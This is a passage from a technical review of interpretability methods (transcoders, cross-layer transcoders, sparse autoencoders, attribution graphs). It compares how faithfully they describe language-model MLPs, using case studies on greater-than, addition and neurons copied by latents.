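Farnik and colleagues tested whether the sparsity of the Jacobians reflects learned computation by resetting the transformer's weights to random values and training new SAEs on it. The Jacobians were considerably sparser for the trained model, with or without the penalty, and the penalty produced a larger relative improvement on that model. So at least some of the sparsity comes from what the model learned, not from the penalty alone.

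A Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes, so the researchers also tested a large one. They lowered one input latent's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5) and compared the effect on an output latent with the Jacobian's prediction. The two nearly matched for 97.7% of the pairs of latents. In a separate sample of 10,000 pairs, the output latent was a linear function of the input latent in 88%, linear above a threshold in another 10%, and neither in 2%.

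This test varies one latent while the others stay fixed, so it can miss interactions. The product $x_1x_2$ is linear in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$, but its slope is $x_2$, which changes from prompt to prompt. The entries of $J$ likewise change, because $\sigma'$ depends on the whole input. Jacobian SAEs therefore give sparse connections, but not the input-invariant weights that transcoders provide.

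Farnik and colleagues do not compare Jacobian SAEs numerically with transcoders, because they think the two methods answer different questions. A transcoder latent identifies a concept that the MLP does some computation with, while a pair of Jacobian SAEs identifies the few input features from which the MLP computed an output feature. A fair comparison would need an automated way to score explanations of a whole MLP circuit, which they say does not yet exist. The first version of their method handles only one MLP at a time, and only plain MLPs, although they expect extending it to gated ones to be fairly easy.

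### What an interpretability score measures

The automated scores in these comparisons concern when a latent is active. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the SAEBench version as a formula:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[\hat y_m=y_m]$$

Here $y_m$ records whether the latent is active in text $m$, and $\hat y_m$ is the language model's guess from the description. The formula does not depend on what the latent writes, so replacing every decoder vector in a transcoder with random numbers would make its output useless without changing its detection and fuzzing scores.

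The loss increase would reflect that damage, but it is a single number for the whole dictionary. A dictionary can have a low loss increase and a high average interpretability score even if many of its most readable latents contribute almost nothing to the output. To find out whether a particular latent takes part in the computation, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes.

Heap and colleagues, cited by Farnik and colleagues, found that SAEs get roughly equal automated interpretability scores on trained and randomly initialised transformers, so high scores don't require a trained model. Paulo and colleagues report no such control for transcoders. They show that transcoder latents are easier to describe than those of MLP-output SAEs, which is useful, but this doesn't establish that transcoders give a better account of what the MLP learned to do.

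### SAEs on the residual stream

Many researchers train their SAEs on the residual stream. Comparing transcoders with these SAEs is a different test, because the SAEs describe more than one layer's contribution. The increases in loss also aren't directly comparable, because errors in reconstructing the stream can damage information from every earlier layer, whereas a transcoder's errors affect only what one MLP adds.

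Paulo and colleagues nevertheless recommend that anyone training several dictionaries consider transcoders on the MLPs instead of SAEs on the residual stream. They cite evidence that SAEs at neighbouring points in the stream learn very similar latents, which wastes training compute, while SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones. This is a reasonable argument about compute, but their own measurements compare transcoders only with MLP-output SAEs. The closest test is the blind rating by Dunefsky and colleagues, in which transcoders and SAEs on MLP inputs were about equally readable. An MLP's input is essentially the residual stream after normalisation.

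A transcoder can't replace a residual-stream SAE for some purposes. Paulo and colleagues could not adapt SAEBench's tests of unlearning and concept erasure, which involve removing knowledge or a concept from the model, because those tests require latents that contain all the information at a position. They point out that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ makes a skip transcoder predict the whole stream after the MLP. But the dense path would then carry the stream's existing contents, and the latents would still describe only part of what the MLP adds.

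## Replacing every MLP at once and testing the resulting circuits

The comparisons so far mostly replaced one MLP at a time. To trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers need dictionaries for all its MLPs at once. Replacing them all is a harder test, because transcoders that each work well alone can fail when combined.

### How errors build up

When a researcher replaces a single MLP, the transcoder receives exactly the input that the MLP would have received. When the researcher replaces them all, only the first transcoder does. Let $x_\ell$ be the original residual stream entering layer $\ell$, and $x_\ell+\delta_\ell$ the stream in the modified model. Leaving aside attention and normalisation, the discrepancy after that layer is

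$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + \big[\mathrm{TC}(x_\ell+\delta_\ell)-\mathrm{TC}(x_\ell)\big] + \big[\mathrm{TC}(x_\ell)-\mathrm{MLP}(x_\ell)\big]$$

The first term is the error from earlier layers, which the residual stream carries forward. The middle bracket is the change in the transcoder's output caused by that error. The transcoder was not trained on inputs containing such errors, so nothing keeps this change small. The last bracket is the transcoder's ordinary error, and it is the only term that training reduces.

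Suppose 17 layers each add an error of length 1. If the errors are perpendicular, the total error has a length of about 4. If they all point the same way, its length is 17. If each layer also enlarges the existing error by 10%, its length is about 40. Attention makes the problem worse because it can spread errors to other tokens, and they can change where the heads attend.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an image model. Performance stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced only the late MLPs, but fell when they replaced every MLP at every token.

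### How often the replacement model agrees with the original

*Circuit Tracing* calls a model with all its MLPs swapped out a replacement model. Its attention layers run as usual, and a CLT supplies every MLP output. The largest CLTs in the study had these scores:

| Original model | Latents | Normalised squared error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

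The 18-layer replacement model matched the original's top prediction on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were short passages from the non-book parts of the Pile, a public text collection. The researchers kept only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

This filter removes easy tokens, so the two models probably agree on more than 50% of tokens in ordinary text. Even when their top tokens match, the other probabilities can differ a lot.

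Agreement rose with dictionary size and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders. The researchers also tried the original neurons, setting every activation below a threshold to zero. CLTs had lower reconstruction error than per-layer transcoders at a given sparsity and scored higher on automated interpretability, and both did much better than the thresholded neurons.

Two details affect how to interpret these comparisons. CLTs have more decoder weights, although the researchers report that CLTs did at least as well with equal training compute. Thresholding is a crude way to make neurons sparse, because nothing compensates for the activations it removes. Shabalin and Piotrowski's retuned neurons, which include a trained correction, are a stronger baseline.

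### A copy that is exact on one prompt

A replacement model that gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record the CLT's error at every layer and token,

$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$$

then add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their recorded values.

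This makes every activation and output probability on that prompt identical to those in the original. It also makes the direct effect of one latent on another's pre-activation linear, because the only remaining nonlinear steps are the latents' own thresholds.

The exact match is no evidence that the dictionary is good. A dictionary whose latents were never active would match just as well, because the error terms would contain every MLP's entire output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the error terms are specific to the input, so the two models are identical only on that input.

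Suppose a poor dictionary for the absolute-value layer $y=|x|$ has only one latent, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. On a prompt where $x=-2$, the latent is 0 and the error term is 2, so the total is correct. If an experimenter then changes $x$ to $-3$, the real layer outputs 3, but the local replacement model still outputs 2 because its error term is fixed.

On some prompts, the error terms hide nearly all of the circuit. In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled capital letters. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the activity on the scrambled words was in error terms.

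Freezing attention hides how the model computed where to attend. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The local replacement model omits this step and shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier and that this promotes "Sally" now. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it shows information flowing from option B to the answer "B", but not how the model determined that 1945 was right.

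### From the copy to an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. It has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents at each token, the error terms, and the most likely output tokens. The edge from node $s$ to a later node $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. This is the factorised attribution from earlier, except that $w_{s\to t}$ now also includes every route through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to its pre-activation, so they fully account for it.

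Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. Inactive latents don't appear in the graph, even if their inactivity matters. For example, researchers found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote declining to answer, and found that latents for familiar people or facts switch them off. To see this, they had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

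Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They then manually group latents that play the same role on the prompt. In the earlier acronym example, three latents respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but all that matters is that the word starts with D.

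### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through latents and how much through errors. Both start by converting the edges into shares. For each node, the researchers take the absolute values of its incoming edges and divide them by their sum. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

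gives the total influence of each node on every other over paths of all lengths.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which compares several ways of making CLTs sparse, defines both scores. The replacement score is the fraction of the token embeddings' influence on the output that passes only through non-error nodes. The completeness score is the fraction of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more.

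The name "replacement score" is misleading because researchers calculate it with the error terms still in place. Shabalin and Piotrowski classify it as a measure of reconstruction. To measure replacement itself, they run the dictionaries without error terms and calculate the KL divergence and the share of top predictions that match.

Suppose every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes. The completeness score is 0.8 for any chain length, but the replacement score is $0.8^2=0.64$ for two steps and $0.8^4=0.41$ for four. So shorter paths can raise a dictionary's replacement score even if the dictionary doesn't explain any single step better.

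This seems to account for much of the advantage of CLTs. *Circuit Tracing* gives scores for one prompt, where the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone":

| Dictionary, 10 million latents | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

If the share of error were the same at every step, these scores would correspond to paths of about 2.2 steps for the CLT and 4.0 for the per-layer transcoders. The researchers measured average path lengths close to these on another prompt, at 2.3 and 3.7. CLTs also scored higher on average over the test prompts, and switching to them improved the graphs more than any other change of method.

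Whether shorter paths are an improvement depends on what the original model does. On a prompt about capitals, the per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven latents that all represent Copenhagen. The CLT merged these into latents in the first layer, which is a useful simplification if the later layers only amplify the signal. But the per-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced each other, and the CLT's graph omitted this reinforcement. The researchers acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful. The toy model described earlier shows that CLTs can skip a step the model needs, which would raise their replacement score.

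The number of active latents also affects the scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four designs, and a JumpReLU CLT had the worst reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score. It had 452 active latents per token, while two of the others had 360 and one had 289, so its graphs had more latents for influence to pass through.

### Testing a graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so anything inferred from it about the original model is a hypothesis. To test these hypotheses, the researchers change latents in the original model and check whether other latents and the output respond as the graph predicts.

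To suppress or boost a latent with activation $a$, they choose a factor $M$ and add

$$(M-1)\,a\,d^{\,\ell}$$

to the MLP output at each layer $\ell$ in some range, where $d^{\,\ell}$ is the latent's decoder vector for that layer. With $M=0$ this removes the latent's contribution, and with $M=-1$ it reverses it. Within the range, they hold the MLP outputs at these precomputed values. Otherwise they might count the same effect twice, since part of what the latent writes at layer 3 may be the original model's response to what it wrote at layer 2. After the range, the MLPs respond normally, but the attention patterns stay frozen.

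Some of the predictions are almost certain to hold. If the graph has a direct edge from latent A to latent B, suppressing A lowers B's input almost by definition, because the edge and the experiment use the same vectors. It is more informative to test whether later effects follow, such as B's effect on C and C's effect on the answer. These tests can't reveal mistakes about attention, because the graph and the experiment both use frozen attention.

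The case studies in *Circuit Tracing* mostly confirmed the graphs, but the tests were lenient. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents, reversed them instead of just removing them, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. In the acronym example, reversing the latent that promotes A as the second letter barely changed the answer, and they saw an effect only with $M=-5$. They suspect they often need such large changes because an intervention captures only part of a mechanism.

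They also tested 20 prompts more systematically, removing each latent in the graph and measuring how much the later latents changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. The graph is therefore a good guide to which effects will be large, though some of this agreement probably comes from direct effects that are almost guaranteed to match.

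In a stricter test, the researchers applied the same disturbance to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors cause the errors in size.

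Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they had lower reconstruction error and better graph scores. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities to CLTs. Their squared error was lower than that of CLTs one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over later layers. CLTs had a clear advantage on graph scores but not on this test, which comes closest to measuring mechanistic faithfulness.

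### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small usually continues with a two-digit number above 37. Hanna and colleagues traced this behaviour to a few attention heads and MLPs, and found that the MLP in the eleventh of the twelve layers was important. Dunefsky and colleagues later studied the same behaviour with transcoders, so they could compare latents and neurons on a circuit that was already partly understood.

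The researchers traced the answer on one prompt back to latents in the eleventh layer, which received their input through a head in the tenth layer. This agreed with the earlier study. They then ran the model on all 100 prompts of the same form, with start years from 1700 to 1799, and picked out the eleventh-layer latents whose activations varied most. The latents with the strongest fixed connections to these, through the same head, included first-layer latents for two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance.

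For each of the top latents, the researchers calculated which start years activate it and which end years it promotes. The three that varied most were each active for start years in some range, promoted end years after that range and suppressed end years before it. A handful of such latents with different ranges is enough to approximate "greater than".

To test whether this description was sparser than one using neurons, they ranked the 100 latents and the 100 neurons in that layer with the most variable activations. They then kept only the top $k$ latents or neurons and set all the others in the layer to zero. The score was the total probability of years after the start year minus that of the remaining years.

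With fewer than 24 units, the latents scored higher than the neurons. A handful of latents recovered most of the original model's performance, while many more neurons were needed for the same score. But adding the 24th latent made the score drop sharply, and even the complete transcoder performed worse than the original model. The researchers note that the 24th latent promotes all years about equally, which they think might explain the drop. That can't be the whole explanation, because raising every year equally doesn't change their relative probabilities. The latent may lower the score indirectly, through the last layer.

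The researchers also plot the results without this latent, but they chose to remove it after seeing the harm it did. Setting units to zero may also put the neurons at a disadvantage. A neuron with a steady activation on all the prompts adds a constant that later layers may rely on, and setting the neuron to zero removes that constant. In a transcoder, the output bias can supply such constants, and the experiment keeps the bias. Replacing each deleted unit with its average activation would make the comparison fairer. The result still suggests that latents give a shorter account of this layer on these prompts than neurons do.

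A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes a later study of the same behaviour, in which Goodfire AI's researchers used a CLT and a single prompt with the start year 1711. Some latents were very specific, such as one that was active only for years ending in a number close to 11 and promoted larger numbers. Others promoted large numbers whatever the start year. One promoted even numbers after odd start years, which doesn't help with this task.

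This account differs somewhat from the one by Hanna and colleagues, mainly because some of the latents are so narrow. The review attributes the narrowness to how sparse transcoders represent computation, and suggests that graphs for many start years would give a more general view. Researchers using dictionaries have repeatedly found relevant structure in this circuit, but the units they find depend partly on the method.

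### Adding 36 and 59

Addition allows a more thorough check, because researchers can run a model on every two-digit problem. *Circuit Tracing* examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph has three main paths, which run in parallel:

- Latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a latent for that pair of digits, which activates latents for sums ending in 5.
- A low-precision path uses the rough size of the two numbers.
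- A path of moderate precision narrows down the size of the sum and leads to latents for sums near 92.

Together these activate latents for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

The latent for a pair of digits looks like an entry in an addition table. The researchers explain why some such step has to come between the digits and their sum. If the two digits $m$ and $n$ contribute separately to a latent, its pre-activation is $f(m,n)=u(m)+v(n)+b$, and therefore

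$$f(1,4)+f(2,3) = f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

A latent for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on both 1+4 and 2+3, which makes the left side positive. It would then also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, where the sum isn't 5. The same limit holds for neurons that apply a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs, so a model built from them also needs an intermediate step. The argument doesn't show that this step is a table of digit pairs.

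Interventions supported the division into paths. When the researchers reversed the latents for the final digit 6, the latents for the pair 6 and 9 and for sums ending in 5 became less active, while those for sums near 92 hardly changed. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself and kept the tens digit. Reversing the latents for the final digit 9 should likewise give 92, but the model answered 91. Reversing the low-precision latents disturbed the estimate of the sum's size but did not affect the final-digit path. The researchers could use the graph to predict which parts would change, but not reliably what the new answer would be.

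The researchers plotted each latent's activation on all 10,000 problems from 0+0 to 99+99, which completely describes what each latent does on this task. The plots revealed mistakes in their earlier labels, which were based on ordinary text. For example, they had labeled the latent for the pair 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5. For most other topics, researchers can't list every input, so similar mistakes would probably go unnoticed.

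The addition table may also come from the dictionary rather than the model. The geometric structure that language models may use for numbers doesn't show up in attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into many separate latents, because their training rewards preserving information but not geometry. They also point out that a graph traces one calculation, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

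### Open replications

Several groups have rebuilt these methods for models that anyone can download. Users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs by the time Lindsey and colleagues published their review there. The open-source Circuit Tracer library first used per-layer transcoders and later added CLTs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides tools for training CLTs and analysing their graphs.

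The replications generally produced sensible graphs, though some pieces were missing or impossible to interpret. For example, Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" partly through latents for Texas, which then activate latents that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin. In many other cases, error nodes were so common that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

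The review also compares dictionary designs on GPT-2 small, using replacement scores on 260 prompts. The researchers gave each design roughly the same number of parameters, so the CLTs had a quarter as many latents as the per-layer transcoders. The CLTs still generally scored higher, though the per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". The ranking was the same on Llama 3.2 1B.

Skip transcoders did less well here than in the single-layer comparisons. On GPT-2, they had lower reconstruction error than plain transcoders but no better replacement scores. The researchers suspect that the linear skip path passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the skip path reproduces lowers reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from earlier latents improves the replacement score. On Llama, the skip path gave a modest advantage overall.

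Another experiment shows that a graph score can worsen slightly while replacement error improves. The researchers further trained skip transcoders for GPT-2 so that the model's predictions would stay closer to the original's with all the transcoders in place and no error terms. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the fraction of variance unexplained barely changed. But the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence in the graphs runs through latents, fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

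The largest open collection is for Google's Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes skip transcoders for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion. Google DeepMind (2025) presents both as tools for working out multi-step computations.

McDougall and colleagues generally found that CLTs gave sparser graphs than per-layer transcoders, as Anthropic's researchers had. They plot the result for one prompt on the 1-billion-parameter model, an acronym for "The National Data Authority", where the CLT needed fewer latents to account for any given share of the influence on the answer. Adding a skip path helped both kinds of dictionary, which agrees better with the review's results for Llama than with those for GPT-2.

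Most of the evidence for CLTs therefore concerns the size and completeness of the graphs, where CLTs have a built-in advantage because they shorten paths. On other measures, per-layer transcoders are closer to CLTs or equal to them. Replacing the image model's MLPs with either type had very similar effects on performance, and the two were about equally faithful in Anthropic's disturbance tests. In the earlier software licence case study, the per-layer transcoders showed an intermediate step that the CLT left out.

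CLTs also take a lot of compute to train. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training one on a single H100, a high-end AI processor, would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B with a larger dictionary and more training text. Tracing circuits in the larger Gemma 3 models with the released dictionaries requires per-layer transcoders.

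## Comparing learned features with the layer's own neurons and across training runs

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output with latents that have little to do with how the MLP works. Two checks help detect this. If the latents describe the MLP's computation, researchers should be able to relate them to the MLP's weights, and training again from a different random start should produce roughly the same latents.

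In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski applied both checks to transcoders for recent language models, and many of the latents that passed were close copies of single neurons. Shabalin had co-written the 2025 paper *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, which recommended transcoders.

### Neurons as a baseline

Training a transcoder is worthwhile only if its latents improve on the model's existing neurons. Researchers had mostly assumed they do, because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Some replaced neurons with the coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. *Circuit Tracing* used neurons but kept those with the largest activations, whether or not they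 affected the answer.

Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. If $m$ is the strength of the preference, the faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{model}}-m_{\text{none}}}$$

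where "none" means that every neuron is at its average. About 200 neurons were enough for a score close to 1, and circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller. Using neurons instead of output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same groups that researchers had found with a CLT in a different model, including neurons for Texas and neurons that promote "Austin". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron's activation could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

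This shows that neurons can support the same kind of circuit analysis as learned dictionaries. But the measured comparison was with SAEs, not transcoders. Small circuits can also still be hard to interpret. The explanation of the Dallas circuit leaves out 234 of its 257 neurons, and the researchers say such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, did include a transcoder. They scored neurons with SAEBench, the public tests described earlier, and one of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

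| Units | Variance explained | Automated interpretability | Probing accuracy | Interpretable to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 100% | 0.710 | 0.827 | 14 of 50 |
| Top 10 neurons per token | 16% | 0.772 | 0.768 | 18 of 50 |
| SAE on the MLP's output | 70% | 0.782 | 0.846 | 15 of 50 |
| Transcoder | 64% | 0.790 | 0.854 | 27 of 50 |

The automated scores are close. Keeping only the ten most active neurons brings the neurons' interpretability score close to the dictionaries' scores, but those ten explain little of the output. The human ratings favour the transcoder, although most of its lead comes from latents for surface patterns such as particular words. The transcoder had 11 latents for broader concepts, and the others had 8 or 9 each.

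### The input direction of a gated neuron

To test whether a latent copies a neuron, researchers need an encoder vector and a decoder vector for both. A plain ReLU neuron has one of each, but a gated neuron has two input weight vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$. Its activation is $a=\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and $u=w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$.

Shabalin and Piotrowski reduce these two vectors to one by looking only at strong activations. When $g$ is large and positive, the neuron nearly computes the product $gu$, as in a bilinear layer. The direction in which $a$ rises fastest is then

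$$\nabla a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

If $g$ and $u$ are about equally large, this points along $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. These two directions match the squares $(g+u)^2$ and $(g-u)^2$ in the earlier decomposition of a product.

Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore split each neuron into two units, one for positive activations and one for negative activations. The positive unit's encoder vector is $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$. The negative unit's encoder vector is $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$, and its decoder vector is the opposite of the positive unit's.

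In Gemma 3 4B, most strong activations had a positive $g$, and both signs of $u$ were about equally common. The average input directions in three layers roughly matched the prediction. The approximation is less accurate when $g$ and $u$ differ in size. For example, if the two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and $u$ is three times $g$, the gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the assumed encoder vector. The derivation doesn't cover weak activations, which are far more common.

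### Latents that copy a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the latents of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs they imitate. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. In most of the transcoders, each latent in a distinct group had encoder and decoder vectors that both closely matched the corresponding vectors of one neuron. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if both cosine similarities exceed 0.6, or 0.7 in some of the tests. By comparison, a random vector in 2,560 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with its closest match among 20,480 others.

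The copies are a minority of most dictionaries, but they are active more than ten times as often as other latents. Two-thirds of the way through each model, at the 0.6 threshold, their shares were:

| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of all latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
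| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% |

The share of latents that copy neurons rises with model size because larger models have more neurons to copy, while the Gemma dictionaries all have about 262,000 latents.

The finding that copies make up over half of late-layer activations depends on the threshold, the layers and the training method. At the stricter threshold of 0.7, averaged over the whole second half of each model, copies made up 14% to 59% of activations and exceeded half in 7 of the 13 transcoders. In TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, copies made up only 13% to 25% of activations.

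A match between weights would mean little if the latent and neuron were active on different tokens. For pairs with similar decoder vectors, the researchers tested whether the neuron's activation predicts when the latent is active. The prediction was almost perfect when the encoder vectors also matched closely, but poor when their cosine similarity was below 0.5. Even a latent that closely copies a neuron is more selective than the neuron. At one layer, the typical copy was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 most active neurons.

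Ye and colleagues had found much less overlap on Gemma 2 2B. They compared only decoder vectors, and 66% of the transcoder's latents had a similarity below 0.3 with every neuron, while 3.2% had a similarity above 0.9 with at least one. They used a stricter threshold and didn't split neurons by sign. A latent that copied the negative side of a gated neuron would have a similarity near −1 with it, so their method would count it as unmatched. They therefore probably undercounted the latents that are copies.

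### Which latents match the layer's Jacobian

The Jacobian also provides a test for the other latents. A latent that doesn't resemble any single neuron could still describe something real, such as a feature spread over ten neurons. If it does, its contribution to the transcoder's Jacobian should match part of the MLP's Jacobian.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, where the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The similarity was still about 0.3 with only the copies included, but about 0.05 with only the other latents. The pattern was similar in the late layers of six transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. In those layers, the same number of the MLP's most active neurons matched the Jacobian better than the transcoder did, by 0.1 to 0.2.

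Because the transcoder has limited rank, the researchers calculated the highest similarity a matrix of the same rank could reach. It was only a little higher than the neurons' similarity, so the rank limit explains why no method reaches 1, but not why transcoders do worse than neurons.

The result is strong evidence that the remaining latents account for little of the layer's response to small changes, but it isn't evidence that they are meaningless. Even a similarity of 0.05 is far above the value of about 0.0004 expected from two unrelated matrices of this size. The test also somewhat favours copies, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. A latent can help predict the output correctly across many texts even if the transcoder's slope is wrong on each one.

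A case study of addition provides a test with larger changes. Earlier work had traced two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a transcoder for that layer that write to the same part of the output, and 63 of them had decoder vectors close to those of the 28 neurons. They removed the contributions of different groups of latents and measured how often the model still added correctly:

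| Latents removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 closely matched latents | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Removing only the other 24 latents, which match less closely, had no noticeable effect, and the researchers suggest that they are artifacts of incomplete training. But that doesn't explain why removing them along with the copies lowers accuracy by another 45 points. More likely, the two groups partly substitute for each other, so removing either one alone doesn't make the answer fail completely. If so, the 24 latents do contribute to the calculation, although removing them alone doesn't show it.

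### Which latents return when training is repeated

For the second check, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. The two transcoders in a pair differed only in their random starting weights. A latent counted as recurring if the other transcoder had a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The counts were:

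| Latents in the dictionary | Recurring | Neuron copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the largest dictionary, about 90% of the copies of neurons recurred, compared with about 1% of the other latents. Making the dictionary 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring latents. The researchers note that the largest dictionary's 22,000 recurring latents are close in number to the layer's neurons after splitting by sign, 20,480. But only about half of those latents are copies, so the similar totals don't show that the transcoder has simply recovered the neurons.

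One reason for the instability is that many latents barely learn, so they stay near their random starting values, which differ between runs. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoder vectors of latents that weren't copies still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting values after training, while those of the copies were almost perpendicular to theirs.

Longer training might make these TopK transcoders more consistent between runs, as it does for SAEs. They trained on about 500 million tokens, compared with the 8 billion that Paulo and colleagues used for theirs.

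The result also changes with the activation function. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents had 67,000 recurring latents but only 13,000 copies, so at least 54,000 latents recurred without copying a neuron. For this design, that contradicts the claim that most recurring latents are copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski report these counts in an appendix and don't explain what the other recurring latents represent. The exception matters because the Gemma transcoders in which they found so many copies also use JumpReLU.

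### SAEs are unstable too

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that its SAE training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much lower agreement between seeds with newer and larger SAEs. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

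By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries and in those with more active latents, and more agreement after longer training. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than those with TopK. The difference between JumpReLU and TopK transcoders also suggests that TopK is less stable.

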